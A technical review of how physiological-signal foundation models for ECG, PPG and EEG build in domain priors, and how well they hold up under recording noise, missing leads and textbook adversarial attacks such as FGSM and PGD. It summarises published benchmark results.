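# Domain priors in foundation models for physiological signals: robustness and adversarial attacks

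## Signals, pretrained models and two kinds of robustness

Foundation models for physiological signals are neural networks that learn from large collections of heart, pulse or brain recordings, mostly without diagnostic labels. Developers then adapt them to particular tasks, such as spotting an irregular heartbeat. Many of these models contain domain priors, meaning knowledge about the signal that enters the model before it learns any task, such as how the channels of a recording relate to one another. This knowledge ought to help a model cope with noisy recordings and unfamiliar equipment, but an attacker who wants a false diagnosis can also use it to find changes to a signal that will look natural.

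### The signals

The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart through electrodes on the skin. A standard clinical recording uses ten electrodes and gives twelve traces, or leads: six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six chest leads (V1 to V6), each showing the heartbeat from a different direction. *Golden Standard or Obsolete Method?* (Stracina, Ronzhina and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical beat. The P wave marks the electrical activation of the atria (the heart's upper chambers), and the thin QRS complex marks the activation of the ventricles (the lower chambers). All the muscle cells of the ventricles are active during the ST segment, which is normally flat, and the T wave appears as they recover. Doctors use the ECG to detect arrhythmias (disturbances of rhythm), heart attacks and thickening of the heart muscle.

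ECG voltages are small. The review *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* gives a typical value of 1 millivolt (mV) and a range of 0.01 to 5 mV. Differences that matter to a doctor can be smaller than the typical value. Under the international criteria quoted in *The Prognostic Significance of QTc Prolongation in Lead aVR*, a new rise of the ST segment by more than 0.1 mV in two adjacent leads counts towards a diagnosis of heart attack. The thresholds are higher in leads V2 and V3, at 0.15 to 0.25 mV. This makes 0.1 mV a useful yardstick for any claim that a change to an ECG is tiny.

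In photoplethysmography (PPG), a diode shines light into the skin of a finger or wrist, and a detector measures how much comes back or passes through. The reading rises and falls as each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the small vessels. Pulse oximeters and smartwatches use PPG to monitor heart rate and blood oxygen. *pyPPG*, a paper on software for analysing the signal, describes detecting atrial fibrillation, a common arrhythmia, as a more recent use.

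Arterial blood pressure is the pressure of the blood against the artery walls. A cuff measures its peak and trough, while a sensor inside an artery records the whole wave, beat by beat. Doctors use blood pressure readings to detect hypertension and dangerous falls in pressure. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Its main diagnostic use is detecting epileptic seizures, for which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls it the gold standard.

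### Artefacts

An artefact is a disturbance in a recording that does not come from the organ under study. The slowest artefact on an ECG is baseline wander, a drift of the whole trace caused by breathing, movement or poor electrode contact. The part due to breathing lies between 0.15 and 0.3 Hz. Jia, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Preprocessing and Denoising Techniques for Electrocardiography and Magnetocardiography*, put its size at around 5% of the ECG's peak-to-peak height, whereas *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* gives about 15%. On a trace 1 mV high, 15% is 0.15 mV, which is more than the ST criterion for a heart attack in most leads. Filtering out slow components removes the drift but can also distort the ST segment.

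Muscle activity is harder to filter because it spreads from 5 to 500 Hz, across most of the band that the ECG occupies. Jia and colleagues give its amplitude as about a tenth of the ECG's. Electrode motion is also hard to filter. When the skin stretches, its electrical resistance under the electrode changes, which produces large waves at 1 to 10 Hz. *A Human ECG Identification System Based on Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition* notes that these waves overlap the heartbeat. Mains interference is a steady hum at 50 or 60 Hz that cables pick up from the power supply, and a narrow filter can suppress it.

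Finally, a lead can go missing, usually leaving a straight line. One electrode can serve several leads, so a single bad contact can affect many of them. Every lead except III, for example, uses the right-arm electrode, either directly or as part of a reference value. Poor recordings are common enough in ordinary practice to matter. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, released 21,837 clinical ECGs with tags for drift, noise and electrode problems, and rated 77% of them as having the highest signal quality.

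### How the models learn

Researchers in this field use the term "foundation model" loosely. *Foundation Models in Electrocardiogram* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines such models as large networks trained on extensive, diverse data, largely without labels, yet it also covers many modestly sized convolutional networks. All of these models first go through general training, called pretraining, and developers reuse the results in later tasks.

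Two methods dominate pretraining. In masked reconstruction, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a recording. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically hide 50 to 80% of a recording's pieces, which the network can restore only if it has learned how one part of a signal constrains the rest. In contrastive learning, the network turns each recording into a vector of numbers, and training pulls the vectors of related recordings together and pushes those of unrelated ones apart. Related recordings may be two altered copies of one signal, or two signals from one person. The choice of pairs matters because the network learns to disregard whatever differs within a pair.

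The encoder is the network that turns a signal into a vector. To make a diagnosis, developers place a small classifier, called the head, on top of it. They can then use linear probing, which trains only a linear head and leaves the encoder frozen, or fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters. *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026) tried both on four ECG foundation models. It used a learning rate a hundred times smaller for fine-tuning than for the linear head, and limited the size of the updates so that the encoder would not lose what it had learned in pretraining.

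Linear probing is a cleaner way to compare encoders than fine-tuning. The best fine-tuning settings differ from model to model, as *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) points out, so a difference in results may come from the tuning. The two procedures can also lead to different conclusions. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025), which covered seven categories of task, selected foundation models beat strong conventionally trained networks after fine-tuning but only matched them when frozen. A robustness result for a frozen encoder therefore may not hold after fine-tuning.

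A domain prior, in full, is knowledge about a kind of signal built into a model before it learns a task, through data, augmentation (altered copies of training signals), training objective, architecture or equations. The limb leads of the ECG offer a plain example. Lead I is the voltage of the left arm minus that of the right arm, and lead II is the voltage of the left leg minus that of the right arm. Subtracting one from the other gives

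lead III = lead II − lead I,

which is Einthoven's law. The three augmented leads (aVR, aVL, aVF) follow from leads I and II in the same way, so only eight of the twelve leads are independent measurements. A designer could build this in by giving the network just those eight leads, or by penalising any reconstruction that breaks the equation.

### Average case and worst case

Robustness can mean two things. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both using the error set E, which contains all the inputs a classifier gets wrong. Average-case robustness is the probability that a randomly disturbed input falls outside E. Noise and artefacts test this, and so, loosely, does a change of device or hospital, since the change isn't chosen to make the model fail. Worst-case robustness is the probability that no point of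 E lies within a distance ε of a clean input. A point of E within that distance is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make the model give a wrong output.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. For physiological signals, researchers state it in millivolts or in standard deviations of the signal. Most often it caps the change to each value (the max norm), but some researchers cap the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the two types of budget are not comparable. The definitions also assume that the correct answer stays the same after the change. With an ECG, however, a budget above 0.1 mV could let an attacker raise an ST segment past the diagnostic threshold, and a model that then reported a heart attack might be reading the altered trace correctly.

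The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. Let x be the signal, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to x shows, for each value in the signal, whether raising or lowering it makes the output worse. FGSM shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction:

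x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here Π is the projection, which moves the signal back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and repeatedly reached similar losses. This is some reason to treat PGD as a strong standard test among gradient-based attacks, but it does not prove that a model that withstands PGD has no adversarial examples.

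Both formulas use the gradient, so the attacker needs full access to the target model. Insiders and anyone who downloads a public model can carry out this kind of attack, called a white-box attack, and developers also use it to test their own systems. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, as the buyer of a commercial device could. A transfer attack computes the adversarial example on a different model and relies on the target making the same mistake. Attackers often combine black-box access with transfer by querying the target, training a substitute model on its outputs and computing the adversarial example on the substitute.

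### A worked example

A ten-second, 12-lead ECG sampled at 500 Hz has 5,000 samples per lead, or 60,000 values in all. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and reports a disease if the total passes a threshold. The weights all have the same size w, but some are positive and some are negative.

If an attacker changes every value by ε and matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, all the changes move the score the same way, by a total of 60,000 · w · ε. If a coin flip decides each direction instead, most of the changes cancel. The average effect is then zero, and the typical effect, the standard deviation, is √60,000 · w · ε, or about 245 · w · ε. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 245 times as far as a typical random one, even though each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

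The factor varies with the classifier and the noise. A score that used only the eight independent leads would have 40,000 inputs and a factor of 200. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved that, for a linear classifier with d inputs and a cap on the change to each input, the factor is of order √d when the weights are similar in size and shrinks to about 1 when the classifier depends on a single input. They also covered correlated noise, for which the factor can be much smaller. Baseline wander is correlated noise that shifts hundreds of neighbouring samples together, so it may change a score much more than independent noise of the same size.

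Neural networks are not linear, and how far the example applies to them has been disputed. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the √d relation to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between their classes curves only slightly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of a network, with more bends in the attack's direction than in a random one. Both findings can hold, because a boundary can bend often and still be nearly flat overall. For a real network, however, the figure of 245 is best read as an illustration of scale.

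Ford and colleagues argue that noise and adversarial attacks test the same weakness in image classifiers. If a linear classifier errs with probability μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its nearest error lies at a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) from the original input, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The image networks they measured came close to this relation. Training on noisy images and training on adversarial examples each improved both kinds of robustness.

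The link is real, but it offers little reassurance for an input as long as an ECG. Suppose the 60,000-value score fails only once in a million trials when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 mV is added to every value. The formula then puts the nearest error at a Euclidean distance of 0.475 mV, or about 0.002 mV per value if spread evenly over the recording. That is a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation and only twice the smallest voltage step that PTB-XL stores.

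An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this. They trained networks to read handwritten digits with one of two kinds of random noise added to the images, then attacked them with FGSM. The networks misread 86% and 90% of the adversarial images, compared with 89% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 18%. These were image classifiers, so the size of the gap in an ECG model still has to be measured. But random changes tend to cancel out whatever the kind of input, so a good result under random noise is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

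## How physiological knowledge enters a pretrained model

A training procedure cannot use physiology until a designer has turned it into a rule. In contrastive learning, that rule usually concerns pairs. Most contrastive encoders for heart and pulse signals minimise some version of the same loss. For two related recordings with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, it is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ].

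Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, k runs over the other recordings in the batch (the group that the network processes together), and the constant τ sets how much weight the loss gives to unrelated recordings with similar vectors. The loss has no physiological terms, so physiological knowledge must enter through the choice of which recordings count as related. In masked reconstruction, designers instead choose which parts of a signal to hide.

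### The heart as an arrow in space

Gopal, Han and colleagues (2021), in *3KG*, made altered copies of an ECG by using the geometry of the leads. All twelve leads record one electrical process from different directions, so a fixed matrix can convert them, approximately, into a vectorcardiogram: an arrow in three-dimensional space whose length and direction change through the heartbeat. 3KG turns and stretches this arrow, then converts it back into twelve leads:

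x′ = D S R D⁻¹ x.

The vector x holds the lead voltages at one moment. The inverse Dower transformation D⁻¹, a matrix with 3 rows and 12 columns, reduces them to three coordinates. R rotates the resulting three-dimensional vector by a random angle of up to 45° about each axis. S stretches or shrinks each coordinate by a random factor of up to 1.5, and D restores the twelve leads. Finally, the method blanks out half of each lead.

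3KG pairs two such copies of one ECG and also pairs the leads of a recording with one another, passing each lead through the encoder separately. The encoder thus learns to ignore the heart's orientation in the chest, the size of its signal along each axis, which half of the recording is missing and, to some extent, which lead it has received. Gopal and colleagues justify the rotation and scaling by arguing that hearts naturally vary in structure and orientation without much clinical consequence. They built this assumption into the method by hand, so training on the data could not correct it.

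The benefit was measured by freezing 3KG's encoder and training a linear layer to recognise 23 diagnoses in a public collection of 43,134 ECGs. The score was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a positive case above a negative one. With 1% of the labels, 3KG reached a mean AUROC of 0.826, against 0.757 for the best earlier self-supervised method, which pairs ECGs from the same patient. The reported gain of 9.1% is relative; the absolute difference is 0.069. With all the labels, an ordinary supervised network scored slightly higher than 3KG (0.898 against 0.890), so the prior mainly reduced the number of labels needed.

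In a simpler version of the method, raising the rotation limit from 5° to 45° increased the AUROC at 1% of labels from 0.771 to 0.801. Rotation with blanking gave 0.812, and adding scaling did not increase it further.

The gains varied by disease. Average AUROC exceeded that of a network trained from scratch on the same 1% of labels by 0.22 for conduction disorders and 0.17 for rhythm disorders, but by only 0.04 for abnormalities in the waveforms of several leads. This pattern could come from training the encoder to ignore the heart's orientation, from pairing the leads with one another, or from averaging the twelve lead vectors before diagnosis, which hides where an abnormality appeared. Gopal and colleagues say they cannot attribute the result to one component.

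The transformation also loses information before any rotation, because the arrow has only three coordinates for the eight independent leads. Whatever it cannot represent disappears from both copies. A 45° rotation is also large by clinical standards. Seen from the front, the main direction of the ventricles' activation normally lies between about −30° and +90°. Rotating a direction of 60° by 45° gives 105°, which a doctor would report as right axis deviation, yet training pulls the two vectors together.

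Adding realistic noise is a more obvious augmentation, but it draws on less physiology. Gopal and colleagues tested SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with added baseline wander, mains hum and muscle noise. It scored 0.744 with all the labels, barely above the 0.740 it scored with generic cropping and blanking. *SiamQuality* applies the idea to PPG by training an encoder to produce similar vectors for clean and poor recordings of similar physiology.

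### Choosing what to hide

Blanking out a random half of an ECG takes no account of where the information lies. Bo, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining ECG Data with Adversarial Masking Improves Model Generalizability for Data-Scarce Tasks*, let a second network choose. The word "adversarial" refers here to a contest between two networks during training, and has nothing to do with an attack on a finished model. The objective is

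min over E, max over A of [ L_con(E, A) − L_sparse(A) ].

The encoder E lowers the contrastive loss L_con between a whole ECG and its masked copy, while the masking network A raises it. The penalty L_sparse grows when a mask covers almost nothing or almost everything.

The masking network learned to cover the QRS complex with one of its two masks and the rest of the trace with the other, without being given any information about the shape of a heartbeat. It learned this division from the data, although its designers chose to use masking. The encoder is trained to place an ECG without its QRS complex close to the complete ECG, which encourages it to learn how the rest of the beat relates to the missing part.

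On a task with four classes of heart rhythm, a linear layer on the frozen encoder reached 72.6% accuracy with 1% of the training labels (about 85 ECGs), compared with 70.7% for one on a 3KG encoder. With all the labels, the 3KG encoder did better, at 86.4% compared with 85.1%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Combining the two methods gave a clearer improvement, reaching 79.9% with 1% of the labels and 88.8% with all of them. Hiding the peaks worked as well as learned masks with all the labels, but reached only 62.3% with 1%.

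Bo and colleagues also tested the encoders on predicting the patient's sex. With all the labels, 3KG scored 64.1%, below the 68.2% of a network with no pretraining, while learned masks scored 70.5%. Perhaps the size and direction of the heart's signal carry information about sex that an encoder learns to discard under 3KG, but the experiment did not test this.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA-PPG*, set up a similar contest for PPG and ran into a problem. Their encoder has to predict what the masking network hides, and artefacts are the hardest thing to predict because they follow no pattern. Left to itself, the masking network hid artefacts, and the encoder fitted itself to noise. (A contrastive loss is probably less prone to this, since hiding noise does not make two copies harder to match.) Their remedy was a score, written by hand, for each one-second patch of signal:

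S = ½ S_amp + ½ S_skew.

S_amp is high when a patch varies about as much as the rest of the recording and stays within a plausible range. S_skew is high when the patch's values are lopsided, as in a real pulse, which rises quickly and falls slowly. Random noise tends to be symmetrical, so it scores low. Training adds twice the standardised score to the masking network's outputs before converting them into probabilities. If the network's outputs are equal for two patches, the one whose score is a standard deviation higher is e² (about seven) times as likely to be hidden first. The score steers the masks towards the main peaks of the pulse, and the network then learns which of the remaining choices are difficult.

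The encoder predicts entries in a codebook, a learned list of typical one-second patterns, rather than the raw wave. Guo and colleagues adapted the codebook from models of EEG and ECG. A decoder must be able to use the entries to reproduce the strength of each frequency in a patch. Training also keeps each patch's representation close to that of a rescaled or noisy copy, so that artefacts do not get their own entries.

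Guo and colleagues criticise contrastive PPG models for treating variations in the dicrotic notch, a small dip after the main peak of the pulse, as noise. Their own codebook runs some of the same risk, because the frequency target leaves out phase, which helps determine the shape of a wave, and the second rule trains the encoder to ignore small differences.

Guo and colleagues pretrained SIGMA-PPG on more than 120,000 hours of recordings from operating theatres and intensive care. After fine-tuning, its average results on 12 tasks were better than those of five other PPG models. It did less well on wrist recordings when its weights were frozen. On a stress task with 15 people wearing a wristband, the frozen model's AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.999 after fine-tuning. The frozen encoder from *Pulse-PPG* (2025), pretrained on wearable recordings from daily life, scored 0.969. Guo and colleagues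 conclude that "fine-tuning is still necessary for robust cross-domain generalization". Their prior, a description of what a clean pulse looks like, evidently did not make up for the lack of wrist data in pretraining.

### Pairs and targets from the pulse wave

The resistance of the blood vessels changes in conditions such as hypertension and diabetes, and this alters the shape of the pulse. Pillai, Spathis and colleagues (2025), in *PAPAGEI*, built three measures of that shape into pretraining:

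- sVRI = mean signal after the main peak ÷ mean signal before it
- IPA = area under the wave before the dicrotic notch ÷ area after it
- SQI = skewness of the signal, averaged over five-second windows, as a sign of quality

Their model PaPaGei-S sorts ten-second segments into eight bins by sVRI and treats two segments from the same bin as a pair, even when they come from different people. Additional heads predict the other measures, and the total loss is

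L = 0.6 L_sVRI + 0.4 (L_IPA + L_SQI).

The pairing trains the encoder to discard the person's identity and preserve the balance of the wave around its peak. The predictions make it keep some information about the notch and signal quality. To protect the shape of the wave, Pillai and colleagues augmented the signals only by cropping them and adding noise, without flipping or rescaling. They chose all three measures and the number of bins by hand, while the encoder learns how to recognise these properties in a raw signal.

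Pillai and colleagues report that PaPaGei improved classification by an average of 6.3% and regression by 2.9%, across at least 14 of 20 tasks. Later comparisons are less favorable. In Guo and colleagues' tests of frozen encoders, PaPaGei-S averaged an AUROC of 0.66 over six classification tasks. PaPaGei-P, which simply pairs segments from the same person, averaged 0.68, and Pulse-PPG averaged 0.88. The Pulse-PPG team notes that PaPaGei was trained only on clean clinical recordings. Pulse-PPG is also larger, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the training data, but they provide no evidence that the shape measures alone transfer well.

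*MorphologyFM* (Feng, Zhang and Li, 2026) uses waveform shape to choose which parts of a signal to hide during training. The model receives simultaneous ECG and pulse-oximeter recordings from intensive care. A detector finds the heartbeats, and training then hides whole components: a P wave, QRS complex, ST segment or T wave in the ECG, and a complete rise, fall or peak in the pulse wave. The encoder cannot fill such a gap by interpolating between neighbouring samples, so it has to use the other waves or the other signal. Training combines this reconstruction with two contrastive losses, one that matches the ECG with the simultaneous pulse wave and one that matches two altered copies of a recording.

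With everything else fixed, masking whole components gave an average score of 89.6 over four tasks, compared with 87.9 for random masking. Increasing the pretraining data from 100,000 to 10 million segments had a larger effect, raising the score from 84.8 to 89.6. All these figures come from one critical-care database.

Feng and colleagues describe their alterations as preserving waveform shape, but some of them change quantities that doctors measure. Dividing each signal by its spread removes absolute voltage, and temporal stretching changes the length of every interval in the beat. Baseline wander can shift the ST segment. The reconstruction loss trains the encoder to keep the details of the waveform, while the contrastive loss trains it to discard some of them. How much of a particular clinical sign the encoder keeps depends on training and has to be measured.

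A ten-second recording can show the shape of a pulse, but it reveals little about how the intervals between beats vary over minutes. *RAE-PPG* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an encoder on progressively longer recordings, introducing each of sixteen properties calculated from the PPG signal once the input is long enough to measure it. Training starts with nine properties at 10 seconds, including pulse rate and local shape. It adds two at 30 seconds, one of them the variation between successive beats, and the last five at 240 seconds. Each stage updates a new group of parameters and freezes the earlier ones, so the encoder cannot overwrite what it learned from short recordings. With its weights frozen, the encoder had the best score on 12 of 18 tasks in a comparison with five other PPG models.

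*WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs different 15-second segments from the same person in its contrastive stage, using wearable PPG and motion recordings from 324,000 people. It doesn't use altered copies of a segment because adding jitter or changing the scale can destroy fine physiological detail. Pairing segments avoids damaging the wave but introduces another invariance, meaning that the model's output stays the same under a given kind of change. The encoder learns a person's stable traits and learns to suppress anything that comes and goes between segments. A second network then processes a week of these segment vectors, along with learned codes for the time of day and day of the week. The model therefore learns the daily rhythm from the data, using a calendar that its designers built in.

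### Learning from ECGs and clinical reports

A PPG model can also learn from a second signal instead of a list of pulse features. In *AnyPPG*, Nie, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a PPG encoder to match the vector that an ECG foundation model, ECGFounder, produces for the same ten seconds. They kept the ECG encoder frozen and used a contrastive loss that pairs simultaneous PPG and ECG segments. The training data were 109,909 hours of paired recordings from 58,796 people. Given a PPG segment, the trained model picked the right ECG from 512 candidates 76% of the time.

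The designers decided that the pulse and ECG signals should agree, and the encoder learned which pulse features made agreement possible. Representing a disturbance at the finger does little to improve agreement, because the disturbance usually has no counterpart in the ECG. The same is true of a real change in the arteries that doesn't affect the ECG. ECGFounder also brings in human judgement indirectly, because it was trained on more than 10 million ECGs with diagnostic labels.

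Nie and colleagues also trained SimCLR on the same PPG recordings, to separate the effect of the ECG from that of the data. With both encoders frozen, ECG guidance cut the heart-rate error from 7.6 to 5.5 beats per minute on BUT PPG, a portable-device dataset of 50 people. On a large blood-pressure dataset, guidance barely changed the systolic error (15.6 mmHg with it, 15.7 without), and the diastolic errors were equal. AnyPPG came first on 13 of 15 tasks overall.

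That ranking may not hold on other datasets. On a different heart-rate dataset, Guo and colleagues measured an error of 19.0 beats per minute for the frozen AnyPPG encoder and 6.9 for Pulse-PPG, whereas Nie and colleagues had found AnyPPG better. *A robust PPG foundation model using multimodal physiological supervision* takes a looser approach than AnyPPG. It uses ECG and breathing signals to select which recordings to contrast, so noisy PPG segments can stay in the training set.

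Clinical text can do the same for the ECG. *Zero-Shot ECG Classification with Multimodal Learning and Test-time Clinical Knowledge Enhancement* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MERL, a model pretrained on 771,693 ECGs and their reports. One encoder turns the signal into a vector and another does this for the text, and the contrastive loss brings each ECG's vector close to that of its own report. To recognise a disease, MERL compares the vector of a new ECG with the vector of a written description, so it needs no labelled examples for that task, an approach called zero-shot classification. Its average AUROC over six public datasets was 0.752, higher than that of self-supervised encoders with a linear layer trained on 10% of the labels.

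Liu and colleagues also object to cutting out parts of an ECG or dropping leads, because the altered copy may no longer mean the same thing. For their second kind of pair, they made two copies of the ECG's vector and randomly set about a tenth of the numbers in each to zero, which leaves the trace intact. When the model is in use, a language model adds further knowledge by looking up each disease in clinical databases and writing a fuller description, with subtypes and typical signs.

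An encoder trained with clinical reports is trained to preserve what doctors write down, and subtle signs that they rarely mention have less influence on training. *Knowledge-enhanced Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with Arbitrary-Lead Inputs* (2025) offers some support for this. Its model, K-MERL, learns from cardiac terms that a language model extracts from the reports. Both K-MERL and MERL did worse on disease classes that did not appear among those terms. The unseen diseases may also have been harder to recognise, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the text.

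*Information-theoretic Multimodal Representation Learning for Electrocardiogram Signals* (2026) aims to prevent such losses by preserving ECG-specific structure while also aligning the signal with text. Its results suggest that the balance between the two matters. *HiPPT* (2026) extends text alignment to wearable PPG.

### Priors and the signs they might affect

Designers can also write physiology into a model as equations, mainly to estimate blood pressure from pulse waves. For the methods above, the table separates what people specified from what the models learned in training. Learned rules aren't necessarily neutral, since AnyPPG is influenced by the labels used to train its ECG encoder, and MERL by how doctors tend to write reports. The last column lists possible failures inferred from the training rules, not measured ones.

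| Prior | Fixed by hand | Inferred from data | Invariance or structure taught | Clinical sign that might be affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3KG: rotated and scaled heart vector | Transformation and its limits | Features that survive it | Same vector for different heart orientations and signal sizes | Axis deviation; high voltages from thickened heart muscle |
| Adversarial masking of the ECG | Number of masks and sparsity penalty | Position of the masks | Same vector with the QRS complex or the rest of the trace hidden | An abnormality confined to one wave, such as a wide QRS complex |
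| SIGMA-PPG: guided masking and codebook | Amplitude and skewness scores | Final masks and codebook entries | Same code despite noise or rescaling | Small changes in the dicrotic notch; isolated weak pulses |
| PaPaGei-S: pulse-shape pairs | Three measures and eight bins | How to recognise them in a raw signal | Similar vectors for people with similar sVRI | Changes in shape or rhythm that the measures miss |
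| MorphologyFM: masking of whole waves | List of waves and alterations | Relations between waves and between signals | Hidden waves follow from the rest; voltage and stretching matter less | Low voltage; long QT interval; ST shift |
| RAE-PPG: staged targets | Sixteen properties and when to add them | How to recognise them in a raw signal | Short-term and long-term features of the pulse | Signs outside the sixteen properties |
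| WavesFM: pairs from one person | Pairing rule and calendar | Personal traits and daily rhythms | Similar vectors for one person at different times | Brief episodes of atrial fibrillation |
| AnyPPG: guidance from the ECG | Pairing of simultaneous signals | Pulse features that match the ECG | Preserves what the two signals share | Stiff arteries without ECG changes |
| MERL: guidance from reports | Pairing of ECG and report | ECG features that match the text | Preserves findings that doctors describe | Subtle signs that reports leave out |

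## Performance under noise, artefacts and missing leads

To test how well a model handles poor recordings, researchers usually degrade clean ones by a known amount and measure how far its scores fall.

### Building a noise test

ECG researchers often take their artefacts from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which contains half-hour, two-channel recordings of baseline wander, muscle activity and electrode motion. They cut out an excerpt n, scale it and add it to a clean signal x. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels (dB), determines the scaling:

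x_noisy = x + n · √( Pₓ / (Pₙ · 10^(SNR/10)) ).

Pₓ and Pₙ are the power of the signal and of the excerpt, where power is the mean squared deviation from the average. At 0 dB the signal and the added noise have equal power, and each 10 dB decrease multiplies the noise power by ten.

Suppose an ECG lead has a standard deviation of 0.2 mV and the noise excerpt has a standard deviation of 0.5 mV. Their powers are then 0.04 and 0.25 mV². For an SNR of −5 dB, the formula multiplies the excerpt by 0.71, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.36 mV, more than three times the 0.1 mV ST criterion for a heart attack. The noise on this lead would fall to 0.1 mV only at an SNR of about +6 dB.

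When several independent artefacts occur together, their powers add. In the ECG denoising study *DR-net-Mamba*, Morel, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2026) combined baseline wander at 0 dB, muscle noise at 5 dB, electrode motion at 10 dB and Gaussian noise at 20 dB. The total noise power was 1 + 0.32 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.43 times the signal power, an overall SNR of about −1.5 dB. They took the training noise from the first 15 minutes of each recording and the test noise from later minutes, so a network could not score well by memorising excerpts.

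The SNR is only a relative measure. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark of EEG models, that the "clean" recordings already contain some noise.

A model may score well on noisy signals because it trained on the same kind of noise, rather than because it has physiological knowledge. An ordinary supervised network might then do equally well with the same training. A model can also lose little accuracy under noise because it was already inaccurate on clean signals, so its clean score matters too.

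### Training on the noise used in the test

In an early controlled comparison, *Self-supervised representation learning from 12-lead ECG data*, Mehari and Strodthoff (2021) pretrained networks on 54,566 ECGs, fine-tuned them to recognise the 71 labels of PTB-XL and then added noise to the test recordings. They generated the noise from formulas, using slow waves for baseline wander, a 50 Hz hum with its harmonics, Gaussian noise for muscle activity and sudden steps for electrode motion. They tested six noise levels, from −2.2 to −14.8 dB, but considered levels of −10 dB and worse rare in practice.

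They pretrained a convolutional network with 0.93 million parameters using BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of a recording. One version used generic alterations, cropping the signal and blanking out part of it, and another used the four kinds of noise. They also tested a larger recurrent network, with 5.8 million parameters, which reads the ECG step by step. Its pretraining method, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), trains it to predict its own representation of the signal up to 0.12 seconds ahead.

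| Network | Pretraining | Clean AUROC, frozen | Clean AUROC, fine-tuned | Robustness compared with the same network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | – | 0.924 | – |
| Convolutional | BYOL, crops and blanks | 0.878 | 0.929 | Lower |
| Convolutional | BYOL, physiological noise | 0.830 | 0.926 | Higher |
| Recurrent | None | – | 0.932 | – |
| Recurrent | CPC | 0.927 | 0.942 | Higher |

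Mehari and Strodthoff published the noisy scores only as curves, but the ordering is clear. The convolutional network pretrained with noise was the most robust overall. Both recurrent networks were less robust than the convolutional ones, even though the pretrained recurrent network had the highest score on clean data. Even without pretraining, the simpler convolutional network did better under noise than the pretrained recurrent one.

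The two BYOL versions used the same network, data and pretraining method, so the difference between them is good evidence that the choice of augmentation matters. The effect also persisted after fine-tuning on recordings without added noise. The noise augmentation lowered AUROC by 0.048 when the encoder was frozen, but by only 0.003 after fine-tuning, which is within the variation between training runs. But the test noise came from the same formulas as the pretraining noise, and the supervised network never trained on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining teaches noise tolerance better than adding noise during supervised training.

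*TolerantECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger and more recent model with the same gap in its evidence. It pretrains an encoder on about 800,000 ECGs, partly by aligning each ECG with a text description of its diagnoses. The rest of the training uses eight badly damaged and two mildly damaged versions of each recording. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, called the teacher, receives only the two milder versions, and the encoder learns to produce outputs like the teacher's for all ten. Training alternates between noise and missing leads, with a separate teacher for each.

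Pretraining, fine-tuning and testing all used noise from the MIT-BIH database at −10 to 0 dB. Nguyen and colleagues do not report separating the noise excerpts used for training from those used for testing. They fine-tuned every model on the same mixture of clean and damaged ECGs, which makes the comparison between pretrained models fairer. The table gives the AUROC for all 71 PTB-XL labels. ECG-FM is a larger transformer model designed to cope with missing leads, while the BYOL model shares TolerantECG's encoder architecture and pretraining ECGs.

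| Test ECGs | TolerantECG | ECG-FM | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.915 | 0.874 | 0.895 |
| Noisy | 0.912 | 0.869 | 0.883 |
| Missing leads | 0.903 | 0.870 | 0.877 |
| Noisy, with missing leads | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.866 |

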